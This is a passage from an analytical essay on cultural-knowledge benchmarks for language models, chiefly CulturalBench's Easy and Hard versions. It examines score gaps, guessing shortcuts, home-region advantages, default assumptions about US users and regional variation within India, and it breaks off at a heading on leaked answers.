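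Testing new groups of local people on questions about their own regions could help. If people from the Middle East did worse than people from North America, the Middle Eastern questions would probably be harder or have less reliable gold answers. The existing human scores are not suitable for this comparison because they probably come from the same votes that decided the gold answers.

Another solution is to ask the same things about every country. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) covers nine countries with four kinds of fact: when leaders were born, when wars began, and where national parks and UNESCO sites are. The lists of leaders, wars, parks and sites come from English Wikipedia. But some countries' parks and leaders may be more famous than others', and the questions don't cover everyday customs.

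### Do developers have a home advantage?

Chiu and colleagues also compare models by where their developers are based. They report that GPT-4o outperformed local companies' models on those companies' own cultures, such as the French company Mistral's on European culture and the Chinese company DeepSeek's on Chinese culture. A reader might conclude that being based in a region doesn't help a developer build models that know the local customs.

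The paper's text reports a score of 61.3% on East Asia for DeepSeek V3, but its results table lists that score for DeepSeek R1 and 44.4% for V3. Both percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 243 (149 and 108), so the table is probably right.

DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained model as V3 and then trained it to reason at length before answering. The two models learned from largely the same text, yet R1 scored 17 points higher. Much of the difference probably comes from how well each model handles four separate true-or-false judgements, rather than from how much each has read about East Asia. A comparison between V3 and an American model could be distorted in the same way.

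The East Asian group also includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as China, and a company in Hangzhou has no obvious advantage on questions about Korean weddings. The European group is even broader, with 287 questions on 11 countries, from the Netherlands to Ukraine, in the October 2024 version. A French developer might have a home advantage on only one of those countries.

Even a comparison limited to China would not settle the question, because a strong foreign model can beat a local one that does have a home advantage. Suppose that an American model gets 70% everywhere, while a Chinese model gets 50% on other countries and 61% on China. The American model wins on China by nine points. But the Chinese model does 11 points better at home than elsewhere, and the American model does no better on China than elsewhere. A fair measure of the home advantage compares these two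 differences:

home advantage = (local model on home region − local model elsewhere) − (foreign model on home region − foreign model elsewhere)

In this example it is 11 points. Because both models answer the same questions, the calculation also removes much of the effect of some regions having harder questions. CulturalBench's results by region would allow this calculation, but knowing that GPT-4o came first is not enough. Its lead does show which model a user should have preferred at the time.

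Studies that use local languages do find signs of a home advantage. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, tested six Chinese and four American models on 629 questions about traditional Chinese culture, including history, poetry and opera. The models had no web search and could not reason at length before answering. On average, the Chinese models scored 6.5 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 higher on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 higher on short-answer questions.

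The last of these gaps is based on only 29 questions, but Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, got 24 of them right, while GPT-5.1 got six.

Some of the Chinese models' lead may come from having the test questions in their training data. Liu and colleagues took the questions from GitHub, a public website for sharing code and data, and cite a 2018 university competition as the source. Models trained on more Chinese web pages were more likely to have been trained on both the questions and their answers. Kimi-K2 got all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in questions right, which is consistent with either memorization or an easy test. The questions also cover classical culture as taught in school, while CulturalBench is mostly about daily life.

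Zhang and colleagues offer broader evidence, from roughly 80 models and 13 languages. They selected questions about local culture from existing regional tests and asked them first in the local language, then in English translation. They did the same with questions that required no local knowledge, to allow for models being better at English in general.

Models answered the general questions better in English than in any other language tested. Results on the cultural questions were mixed, and the local language did better mainly for Chinese and French. Zhang and colleagues then took the gap between local-language and English scores on the cultural questions and subtracted the same gap on the general questions. After this correction, the local language had an advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

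The advantage was larger for models from the region. Chinese-built models gained 0.70 more from Chinese than other models did, models from the United Arab Emirates gained 0.60 more from Arabic, and French-built models gained 0.30 more from French. On the ability scale described above, an increase of 0.70 would take a model from 50% to about 67%. The amount of text available in a language did not explain the advantage.

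These results do not directly contradict Chiu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model gains from being asked in its home language, not whether it knows more about its home country than a foreign model does. Their correction also assumes that a question is equally difficult in both languages. Native speakers checked the translations, but even a good English translation may lose a useful clue in a Chinese term, which would look like an advantage of asking in Chinese.

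Both studies suggest that an English-only test such as CulturalBench could miss some of what local models know. A better test would ask a Chinese and an American model the same questions about China and several other countries, in both English and Chinese. The Chinese model would have a home advantage if its scores on China exceeded its scores on the other countries by more than the American model's did. If that advantage appeared only in Chinese, it would come from how the model retrieves what it knows. If it appeared in both languages, the model would probably know more about China.

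## Why do models score near 90% on one version of CulturalBench and about 60% on the other?

CulturalBench-Easy and CulturalBench-Hard contain the same questions, so the gap between a model's two scores must come from how the questions are asked and scored. Lucky guesses on Easy and questions with several right answers account for some of the gap. Most of it probably arises because, on Hard, a model must judge all four options correctly and decide how good an answer must be to count as "true".

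### One question in both forms

One CulturalBench question asks how people in Indonesia mostly travel on the road, with the options bicycles, motorcycles, cars and scooters. The answer marked correct is presumably motorcycles. In the Easy version, the model sees all four options and replies with one letter.

On Hard, the model gets four separate prompts. Each repeats the question, proposes one of the options as the answer, and asks whether that answer is true or false. Suppose a model responds like this:

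| Proposed answer | Gold answer | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | False | False |
| Motorcycles | True | True |
| Cars | False | False |
| Scooters | False | True |

The model gets no credit, even though three of its four judgements are right. Its mistake is understandable, because a scooter is a kind of motorcycle. The same model could well answer the question correctly on Easy, where it only has to choose motorcycles over scooters.

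### The scores in the 2025 paper

Chiu and colleagues tested 29 models on both versions. The newest of these models is from early 2025, so the scores are a baseline for that time and don't show how well current models do.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.6% | 61.4% | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 60.5% | 28.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 53.5% | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 57.3% | 29.6 |
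| DeepSeek V3 | 84.3% | 38.9% | 45.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73.9% | 21.2% | 52.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 73.8% | 44.7% | 29.1 |
| Aya-8B | 64.8% | 28.7% | 36.1 |

The paper's text gives Aya-8B's 28.7% as the lowest score on Hard, but its results table shows a lower score of 21.2% for Mixtral-8x7B. The text may describe only the 23 models in the paper's main chart.

The two Mixtral models almost tied on Easy, but the larger one scored more than twice as high on Hard. DeepSeek V3 and R1 were less than three points apart on Easy but 18 points apart on Hard. Hard must measure something besides how many customs a model knows, and models differ greatly in it, since models that score about the same on Easy should otherwise score about the same on Hard.

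### Guessing from the country's name

Chiu and colleagues suspect that models can guess their way to a high score on Easy. To show that this is possible, they built a very simple guesser that never reads the question. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A program trained on large amounts of text produces them, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings *a* and *b* are is cosine similarity:

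cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The researchers embedded the country's name and each option using an OpenAI embedding model. The guesser then chose the option most similar to the country's name. For a question about China, for example, it would tend to choose chopsticks over forks. It got 40.4% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The correct option's average similarity to the country's name was 0.166, compared with 0.145 for all options, a small but statistically significant difference.

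This shows that many questions on Easy contain clues in their options. Some of these clues may come from the American customs among the wrong options. But guessing without the question still takes a little cultural knowledge, such as linking chopsticks with China.

The shortcut also can't explain most of the gap. Suppose that o1 knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest as successfully as the embedding method does. Its score on Easy would be

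*k* + 0.404(1 − *k*) = 0.896

which gives *k* = 0.83. Under this fairly generous allowance for guessing, o1 would still know the answers to about 83% of the questions, much more than its 61.4% on Hard.

### Four chances to be wrong

A model can be right about most individual options and still get a modest score on Hard. If it judges each option correctly with probability *p*, and its four judgements are independent, it gets all four right on *p*⁴ of the questions. Under that assumption, o1's score of 61.4% would mean it judges about 88.5% of options correctly. To score 90%, it would have to judge 97.4% correctly.

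The judgements are probably not independent, because a model that doesn't know a custom may both reject the right option and accept a wrong one. This dependence lowers the estimate. If o1 made two errors on every question it failed, it judged 80.7% of the options correctly. If it made only one error each time, the figure is 90.3%, the highest its score allows.

These percentages make the models look better than they are, because most of the options are wrong and a model that always answered "false" would get about 73% of its judgements right. That model would score zero on Hard, because every question has at least one true option and a model gets credit only if it judges all four options correctly.

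On Easy, a model can also rely on the fact that most questions have exactly one right answer. On Hard it can't, because it doesn't see all four options together. If it did, and knew that exactly one was true, it could mark one at random and be right 25% of the time, four times the coin-flip rate. A model that knew only that about a quarter of the options are true, and marked each one "true" with 25% probability, would get 10.5% of these questions right (0.25 × 0.75³).

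### Where a model draws the line for "true"

Suppose a model rates each option's plausibility from 0 to 100 and says "true" to anything above 50. It might rate motorcycles 95, scooters 70, cars 30 and bicycles 5. It would correctly choose motorcycles on Easy but fail on Hard, because it would also call scooters true. For a less familiar custom, it might rate the right answer 40 and the others below 20. It would again choose correctly on Easy but fail on Hard, this time because it would call all four options false.

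A model that always ranked the right answer first would get every Easy question that has one right answer, but it could still do badly on Hard if it couldn't identify which options people in a country would accept. Identifying acceptable options is arguably also part of cultural knowledge. Someone planning a visit may need to know whether a particular gift is acceptable, not just which of four gifts is best.

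The benchmark's cutoff of four votes out of five is partly arbitrary. If all five checkers selected motorcycles and three also selected scooters, scooters would count as false, one vote short, even though most of the checkers accepted them. This hardly matters on Easy, where motorcycles would still be the best answer. On Hard, a model that also accepted scooters would get the question wrong. Without the vote counts, outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

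The prompt doesn't explain the rule either. Its only instruction is "Is this answer true or false for this question?", which leaves unclear whether "true" means the most common custom, a common one, or one that some people follow. Questions with the word "mostly" give some guidance, but many others do not.

### Questions with several right answers

Chiu and colleagues also emphasize that models struggle when a question has more than one accepted answer. Of the 1,696 questions, 142 are of this kind, called multi-mode, and the other 1,554 are single-mode. On Hard, models averaged 20.9% on multi-mode questions and 49.6% on single-mode ones. The gap was 45.5 points for o1, but only 6.1 points for the human checkers. The researchers conclude that models tend to settle on one typical answer and overlook others. For example, a model might accept that Chinese people use chopsticks but deny that they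 use spoons.

The 45.5-point gap between o1's scores on single-mode and multi-mode questions has little effect on its overall score, because less than a tenth of the questions are multi-mode. The gap and the overall score imply that o1 got about 65% of the single-mode questions and 20% of the multi-mode ones right. If it had done as well on the multi-mode questions as on the single-mode ones, its overall score would have risen by about four points, from 61.4% to 65.2%, a small part of the 28-point difference between its scores on the two versions.

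The extra true options alone do not explain why o1 found these questions so hard. It scored 65% on single-mode questions, so it accepted the correct option at least 65% of the time. If its judgements were independent and it was equally good at recognizing any correct option, it should have got at least 42% of the questions with two correct options right (0.65²), and at least 27% of those with three. It actually scored about 20%. The additional correct answers must have been harder to accept than the usual single answer, which fits the researchers' explanation.

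Some of these answers are also strange. One multi-mode question asks how people in India commonly eat, and its four statements are "Using chopsticks", "Eating with a fork and knife", "Eating using hands/fingers" and "Eating with a spoon only". On Easy, the options are combinations of these statements, and all four combinations include the spoon, so a model can find the right one by correctly judging only the statements about hands and chopsticks. On Hard, it has to mark "Eating with a spoon only" as a common way of eating in India, even though the word "only" makes it reasonable to reject the statement.

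For o1, guessing on Easy may therefore account for up to about seven points of the gap, and multi-mode questions for about four. By this rough division, about 17 points come from having to judge each option separately on questions with one right answer. Fairly small error rates could cause a loss that size. A model that knew 83% of the answers, and judged each option on those questions correctly 94% of the time, would get about 65% of the questions right.

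### Short answers and high confidence

Chiu and colleagues limited most models' replies to one token (a word or part of a word) on Easy and two on Hard, so these models had to answer immediately. They exempted o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which reason before they answer and did not allow such limits.

The scores therefore compare models that could reason about each option with models that could not. This difference might explain much of R1's lead over V3 on Hard. But o1 could also reason, and it beat GPT-4o by less than a point, so reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a large advantage.

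A strict limit can also cause a model to be marked wrong because of how it phrases its reply. A model that starts with "The answer is" runs out of tokens before it gets to "true" or "false". Under the all-four rule, if 2% of a model's replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, it would lose almost 8% of the questions it otherwise had right. The paper doesn't report how many replies were unreadable, so it is unclear whether they contributed to Mixtral-8x7B's very low score.

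The researchers also recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to its answer in each of the 6,784 judgements on Hard.

| Probability of the chosen answer | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| 50–90% | 8.2% |
| 90–100% | 26.4% |
| Exactly 100% | 65.4% |

GPT-4o was far too confident. If its probabilities had matched how often it was right, at most about 5% of its judgements would have been wrong. But it failed 39.5% of the questions, and each failed question had at least one error among its four judgements, so at least 9.9% of the judgements were wrong.

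Many of its errors were therefore made with high confidence, and slightly raising or lowering its threshold for "true" would not have corrected them. The threshold may still have been wrong, for instance if the model confidently accepted a second-best answer. Researchers could check this by comparing the probability of "true" across each question's four options. If the gold answer usually had the highest probability, the model would know which option was best but fail to reject the others. However, there could be many ties because so many probabilities were exactly 100%.

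### The same gap in other benchmarks

Newer models show a similar gap on other tests. *CultureForest* has a four-option multiple-choice version and a version that uses the same all-four rule as CulturalBench-Hard. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of dishes and their cooking steps, using both four-option questions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a certain dish. It scored each yes-or-no answer separately.

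| Benchmark | Model | Choosing one of four | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureForest | GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% |
| CultureForest | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% |
| CultureForest | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% |
| CultureForest | Mistral-7B | 82.3% | 3.5% |
| CulturalMenuBench | GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 81.4% |
| CulturalMenuBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 72.5% |
| CulturalMenuBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 78.2% |

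*CultureForest* distinguishes "relative" discrimination, which is picking the best of several options, from "absolute" discrimination, which is judging an option in isolation. Its wrong options are often partly right, because each follows some of the three customs behind a question and breaks others. Mistral-7B scored below 6.25%, the rate expected from coin flips when all four options must be judged correctly. A model will score below that rate if it gives nearly the same answer to every option. The researchers examined Mistral-7B's errors and ruled out formatting problems, so models can get very low scores under an all-four rule even when all their replies are readable.

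*CultureForest* also provides evidence that knowledge is only part of what such a rule measures. The researchers counted a model as knowing a custom behind a question if it accepted a statement of that custom and rejected the opposite statement. Models did better on questions where they knew most of the customs. But GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the leading models, knew the smallest share of the customs.

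CulturalMenuBench doesn't require all four judgements to be right, but accuracy was still lower on its yes-or-no questions than on its four-option ones. Guessing would produce the opposite result, since it succeeds half the time on yes-or-no questions and only a quarter of the time on four-option ones. The gap appeared in all ten languages tested and ranged from 12 to 26 points. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% on the yes-or-no questions, which would become about 44% under CulturalBench-Hard's all-four rule if its judgements were independent. CulturalBench also shows a gap outside English. GPT-4o scored 87.9% on Easy and 57.0% on Hard when volunteers translated the questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong into Chinese.

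Zeng, Gao and colleagues interpret the gap as models failing to apply knowledge they have. They concede that the comparison can't fully separate this from the effect of the format. The two formats also differ in content. The yes-or-no version includes tasks about cuisine types, such as whether two dishes belong to the same cuisine, that are missing from their breakdown of the four-option version, and at least one of these was among the hardest tasks. CulturalBench avoids this difference in content because both of its versions use the same questions.

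In CulturalMenuBench, half the correct answers were "yes", but people and models both answered "no" 58% to 65% of the time. The five people tested were right about 87% of the time. If they answered "no" to 58% of a balanced set, about four in five of their errors were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes". Caution about saying "yes" to a single option therefore doesn't show that a model lacks cultural understanding, since people from the relevant backgrounds are cautious too. If models have the same tendency on CulturalBench-Hard, they would get some questions wrong by rejecting correct options.

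### Scores published in 2026

Studies from 2026 often report a score for "CulturalBench" without naming the version, although the choice can change the result by 30 points or more. The scores usually show which version was used. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, reports 67.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. In Chiu and colleagues' tests, a model of the same name scored 70.2% on Easy and 36.0% on Hard, so the Apertus score is almost certainly from Easy. The scores in Ye and colleagues' x1 study are also far too high for Hard.

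*C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that it tested models on the Hard version. It used 1,228 questions, which are almost certainly the smaller October 2024 set.

| Model | Score | Version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 89.2% | Easy (inferred) | Ye and colleagues |
| o4-mini-high | 82.3% | Easy (inferred) | Ye and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 81.3% | Easy (inferred) | Ye and colleagues |
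| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.1% | Easy (inferred) | *Apertus 1.5* |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 69.9% | Easy (inferred) | *Apertus 1.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.6% | Hard | Zeng, Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | Hard | Zeng, Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | Hard | Zeng, Liu and colleagues |

Qwen3-32B was tested on both versions, in separate studies, and scored almost 37 points lower on Hard than on Easy. The two studies may have used different settings. With thinking turned off, it scored 78.8% on Easy in Ye and colleagues' study, which is still 34 points above its 44.6% on Hard. Someone who compared that 44.6% with another model's 78.1% on Easy, without noticing that the versions differed, would conclude that Qwen3-32B knew far less, even though it scored slightly higher than that model on Easy.

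Zeng, Liu and colleagues also tried training models to score higher on Hard. They searched Wikipedia in several languages for topics that seemed specific to one language's culture, and had a model write 50,000 training examples about them. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 44.6% to 47.0%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 34.8% to 40.8%.

The models' improvement seems to depend partly on the topics of the training examples, and not just on practice with the format, which included multiple-choice questions and judgements about what is appropriate. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on examples about random Wikipedia topics instead, its score fell to 43.3%. However, the difference between the two kinds of training was under four points, or about 45 questions.

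None of these three studies reports a CulturalBench score for a leading closed model released in 2026, so they do not show how much such models have improved on o1's 61.4% on Hard. The *CultureForest* results suggest that a large gap between the formats could remain even if Hard scores have risen. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are all much newer than o1, each lost about 40 points or more when they had to judge every option separately.

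## What do the two benchmarks leave unmeasured?

FORK and CulturalBench both consist of short English questions with fixed options, and CulturalBench's questions specify the place or people they are about. Chatbot users, however, write in many languages, follow regional customs, often don't say where they are, and want help with a task. Researchers have tested models under each of these conditions, and the results suggest that models with good quiz scores don't reliably do well under them. The answers to both benchmarks are also public, so models may have learned them in training.

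### Other languages

Chiu and colleagues deliberately asked every question in English. Models have seen relatively little text in the local languages of some countries, such as Bangladesh, so a model might fail a question in Bengali because it misunderstood the words, even if it knew the custom. Using English avoids this problem and makes regions easier to compare.

To check how much the choice of language mattered, three volunteers translated the 149 questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong into Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and Cantonese respectively.

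| Model and version | English | Chinese | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Easy | 90.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| GPT-4o, Hard | 62.4% | 57.0% | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Easy | 85.9% | 79.9% | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Hard | 55.7% | 52.3% | 5 |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the differences are not dramatic and that testing in English is reasonable. Some of the differences could be due to chance. Whether that is likely for GPT-4o on Hard depends on how many results changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. If eight questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the p-value would be 0.008. If 20 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, it would be about 0.2.

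The larger problem is that Chinese is a poor test of CulturalBench's reason for using English. The paper argues that models may be weak in languages such as Bengali, but it tested Chinese, which has a vast amount of text online. If models are weak in Bengali, an English score will overstate how well they serve people who write in Bengali.

*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud et al., 2026) compared languages more widely. It used 100 question templates, including one about how many of four gifts would suit a friend's wedding. People from 20 countries filled in the templates in English with details from their own culture, then translated the questions into a local language. This produced 1,977 multiple-choice questions, each in two languages.

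| Type of model | English | Local language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with reasoning | 82.4% | 81.1% | −1.3 |
| Closed, without reasoning | 78.1% | 75.8% | −2.3 |
| Open-weight | 60.4% | 53.6% | −6.8 |

Language made little difference to the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in the local languages (88.3%) than in English (87.5%). Scores dropped much more for small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.2% in English to 43.4% in the local languages.

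China was nearly the only country where the models did better on average in the local language, perhaps because several of the models were Chinese. Their scores fell most in languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, and in Arabic dialects. Chiu and colleagues tested Chinese, which was therefore one of the languages least likely to reveal a problem.

Asking in a local language can also help a model. Eriksson and colleagues found that models estimated everyday norms modestly better in the language of the local survey. This fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues that models retrieve some local knowledge more easily in the local language. An English test can therefore make a weak model look more useful than it is to people who write in Yoruba, and can miss some of what a strong model knows about their customs.

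### Differences within a country

CulturalBench leaves out customs on which people from the same country disagree. *Common to Whom?* found many such customs in India and also tested whether models knew the regional answers.

Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 1,630 questions in their own words. Each question named a region. One was about the most common gift for new parents, and the answer was bangles in the south, jewelry in the north, and clothes in the east and west.

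Only 13.4% to 20.9% of the models' answers were fully correct. These figures probably understate the models' knowledge, because another 61% to 75% of answers were partly correct. With half credit for those answers, every model scored between 49% and 53%.

Many answers lost credit for including material that was not in the gold answer. The researchers examined 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct answers and found that 99 added such material, while only 11 left something out. For example, people in the west said that they avoid black on auspicious holidays, but models also mentioned mourning periods, the new moon and particular days of the week. Some of these additions may be true, since the gold answer contains only what at least four of five residents wrote.

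Still, extra information can make an answer less useful. A visitor who wants to know what to wear in Mumbai gains little from a list of every colour Indians avoid on any occasion. The models also did best on traffic and transport, where the regions agreed most often and national knowledge is usually enough.

A second test used underspecified questions like FORK's, but the answers differed by region within India. The researchers took 79 questions with at least three different regional answers and offered these answers as options, without naming a region. All eight models chose the central and northern answers more often than chance would predict. They chose the central answer 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected. Most of them chose western and eastern answers less often than expected.

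The researchers suggest that Hindi text and Bollywood films give central and northern customs more weight in the training data. Models may also tend to choose answers that are common in several regions, which would favour the north and centre because they agree with each other more than any other pair. This can't fully explain the result, because the west agrees with the centre almost as often, yet models under-selected western answers.

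A model can stop defaulting to American customs and still apply Delhi's customs to everyone in India. CulturalBench's Indian questions would not reveal this second bias. Chiu and colleagues hope for annotation tools that can reach more specific local groups.

### National customs and stereotypes

*Common to Whom?* argues that FORK, CulturalBench and other benchmarks reduce diversity within countries to national stereotypes. CulturalBench's question about what type of wedding Indians typically prefer, with the gold answer "Lavish and large weddings", is a good test case for this criticism.

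A general statement about a country isn't necessarily a stereotype. CulturalBench also includes a question about how people in Indonesia mostly travel on the road, which traffic counts could settle. Whether most Indians want a large wedding could be settled by a survey, but respondents would have to be asked about their own wishes. CulturalBench's checkers may only have confirmed a reputation, and a model that repeats it gets credit whether or not the reputation is accurate.

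On CulturalBench-Easy, a model can choose the lavish wedding as the best of four options without labeling it true of most Indians. On CulturalBench-Hard, it has to judge the statement "true", so a model that refuses to generalize about the wishes of more than a billion people gets no credit for the question. Training models to score well on Hard could make them more likely to repeat such generalizations.

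Chiu and colleagues tried to address stereotypes by letting checkers select several answers, partly to find out whether models know only the most typical one. But few questions ended up with more than one accepted answer, and on the others a model has to give the single answer the checkers found most typical.

Elsetohy and colleagues instead told their question writers to avoid stereotypes, tourist facts and obscure trivia, and to draw the wrong options from the same culture. This should help, but their templates can also reward crude inferences. The easiest template gives a friend's last name and asks in which country the friend was most likely born. Models got 92.5% of these questions right. The inference may be statistically sound, but inferences like it annoy people whose families emigrated generations ago.

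Neither FORK nor CulturalBench tests how a model uses a cultural generalization when talking to an individual. A model that correctly answers that Indians typically prefer large weddings would get the same score whether it asks an Indian couple how many guests they want or plans for 500 without asking.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

Of the two benchmarks, only FORK can reveal whether a model defaults to US customs, but its questions force a choice between two options. It therefore doesn't measure how a chatbot answers an open question. A chatbot asked when to drink soup could describe both customs or ask where the user is.

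In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined such open answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o five prompts on each of seven topics, including "My friend is a chef, what dishes can I recommend to them?" They checked the answers against lists of dishes, festivals, garments and other items from 29 countries. On average across the seven topics, both models mentioned items from the United States most often.

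The next table shows the share of answers that mentioned at least one item from the United States or from China.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, US | Gemini 2.5 Pro, China | GPT-4o, US | GPT-4o, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 52% | 20% | 60% | 52% |
| Holidays and festivals | 80% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Clothing and accessories | 0% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Landmarks | 76% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Historical events | 52% | 28% | 20% | 24% |
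| Sportspeople | 96% | 20% | 24% | 0% |
| Sports teams | 88% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Average | 63% | 34% | 53% | 42% |

The American lead depends heavily on the two sports topics. Without them, GPT-4o mentioned China slightly more often than the United States (59% against 58%). The United States led for both models on food, the topic closest to FORK. But China led on festivals and clothing.

The results are also less precise than they look. All the shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 answers per topic, probably five to each prompt. A country could score 20% just because one prompt reliably brought it up. Several prompts also asked about festivals or landmarks "around the world", so they encouraged answers covering many countries and did not test which one a model assumes. A country with a longer list of items also has more chances of a match, and the lists came partly from Wikidata,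 an open database that Stepanyan and colleagues say has gaps for many non-Western countries.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) test more directly which country a model assumes by default. They asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages about facts that vary between countries, such as the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age, without naming a country. They argue that tests that name a country, such as CulturalBench, hide this default because the model doesn't have to assume one.

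In the 11 languages other than English, the models' responses included the American answer 50% of the time on average. Some of this overlap is expected because the local and American answers are sometimes the same. For example, the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. Such coincidences would produce the American answer 26% of the time, which leaves an excess of 24 percentage points.

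Open answers also show how models default to American answers. In 17.5% of responses, models gave a correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one, which is distracting. In another 6.5%, they replaced the local answer with the American one, which misinforms people. For example, a model answered a French question about when the constitution was signed with the date of the US Constitution. A forced choice between two options can't distinguish these cases.

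The 24-point excess may overstate the preference for the United States. The 26% baseline is the chance that one country's answer happens to match the American one, but many models listed answers for several countries, so they had more chances to include the American answer. Models trained to follow instructions gave more answers per question than versions without this training, and they also mentioned the American answer more often.

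The US default varied by topic. The excess was between 23 and 30 points for questions about government, infrastructure and language, but only 7 points for leisure and culture. FORK's food customs are closer to leisure and culture, so a model that shows little US default on FORK could still give people in other countries the US emergency number.

A model's assumptions about a user may not agree with each other. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, asked models which country a user came from, without giving them any clues. Many replies were "unknown", but when the models named a country, they most often chose the United States. Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94% of the time. Yet the same models mostly gave temperatures and distances in metric units, which are not the American convention, while mostly giving prices in dollars. A single percentage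 for "US default" would not describe this behaviour.

### Using what a model knows

Miao and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether models apply their cultural knowledge. They wrote 4,992 conversations in which a user reveals varying amounts about their background and then asks about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer shows. A user who mentions buying the thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, should get the answer in Celsius. Most conversations concerned measurements and prices, because these have a standard form in each country.

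With one clue, the best model from each of the four families tested identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two clues it was almost always right. The same models used the right unit much less often. They could identify the country and the units people use there, but did not combine this information when answering. When Miao and colleagues told them to work out the user's background before answering, most of the gap closed, especially for larger models.

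Models can't be expected to score perfectly, since people who played the chatbot's part also sometimes used the wrong unit. But the models improved after a simple instruction, which shows that missing knowledge was not the main problem. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model picked the right meaning of a culture-specific expression from a list but then mistranslated the expression. Models translated such expressions better when they were asked to explain them first.

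Cultural mistakes can be more serious than giving a temperature in the wrong unit. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested models on 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful.

They tested each model in three ways:

- **Knowledge:** yes-or-no questions, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat.
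- **Behaviour:** ordinary-sounding requests that involve a taboo without mentioning that it is one. A model fails if its reply is offensive, for instance because it goes along with the taboo behaviour.
- **Oversensitivity:** questions that move the taboo to a place where it doesn't apply, such as giving a green hat to someone in Saudi Arabia.

The results below are for English.

| Model | Knowledge questions right | Requests failed |
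|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, with thinking | 76.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 87.0% |

The first four models are almost tied on knowledge, but their failure rates differ by up to 17.5 points. A quiz like CulturalBench would rank them about equal and would not measure the difference that matters most to someone choosing a gift.

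He and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini recognized the taboo but failed to act on it in 68% of cases. That figure probably overstates the model's knowledge. By the same count, it recognized about 95% of the taboos, but it got only 76% of the knowledge questions right. There were more than three of these questions per taboo, so the model may have been counted as recognizing a taboo when it got only some of them right.

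A stricter estimate assumes that GPT-4o-mini guessed whenever it hadn't learned a taboo and was right half the time. Its 76.1% would then mean that it had learned about 52% of the taboos. Even if it failed every request involving the other 48%, it would have to fail on another 24% to reach its overall failure rate of 71.4%. It would therefore still have failed to apply almost half of the taboos it had learned.

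Training can improve a model's behaviour while lowering its score on knowledge questions. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of good replies to such requests. Its failure rate fell from 67.5% to 22.0%, but its accuracy on the knowledge questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69.0%, because it began to identify taboos where there were none. Someone looking only at the accuracy score would have concluded that the training made the model worse. Adding questions about people's values from an international survey reduced this side effect.

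Pushing models too hard to apply what they know about cultures can make them oversensitive. Miao and colleagues warn that a model that adapts its answers to a user's apparent background can reinforce stereotypes and misjudge people who belong to two cultures. It is easy to define when a model should use kilometres, but the right answer to a question about a wedding depends on the couple, and no set of quiz questions about national customs can test whether a model judges that well.

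### Leaked answers

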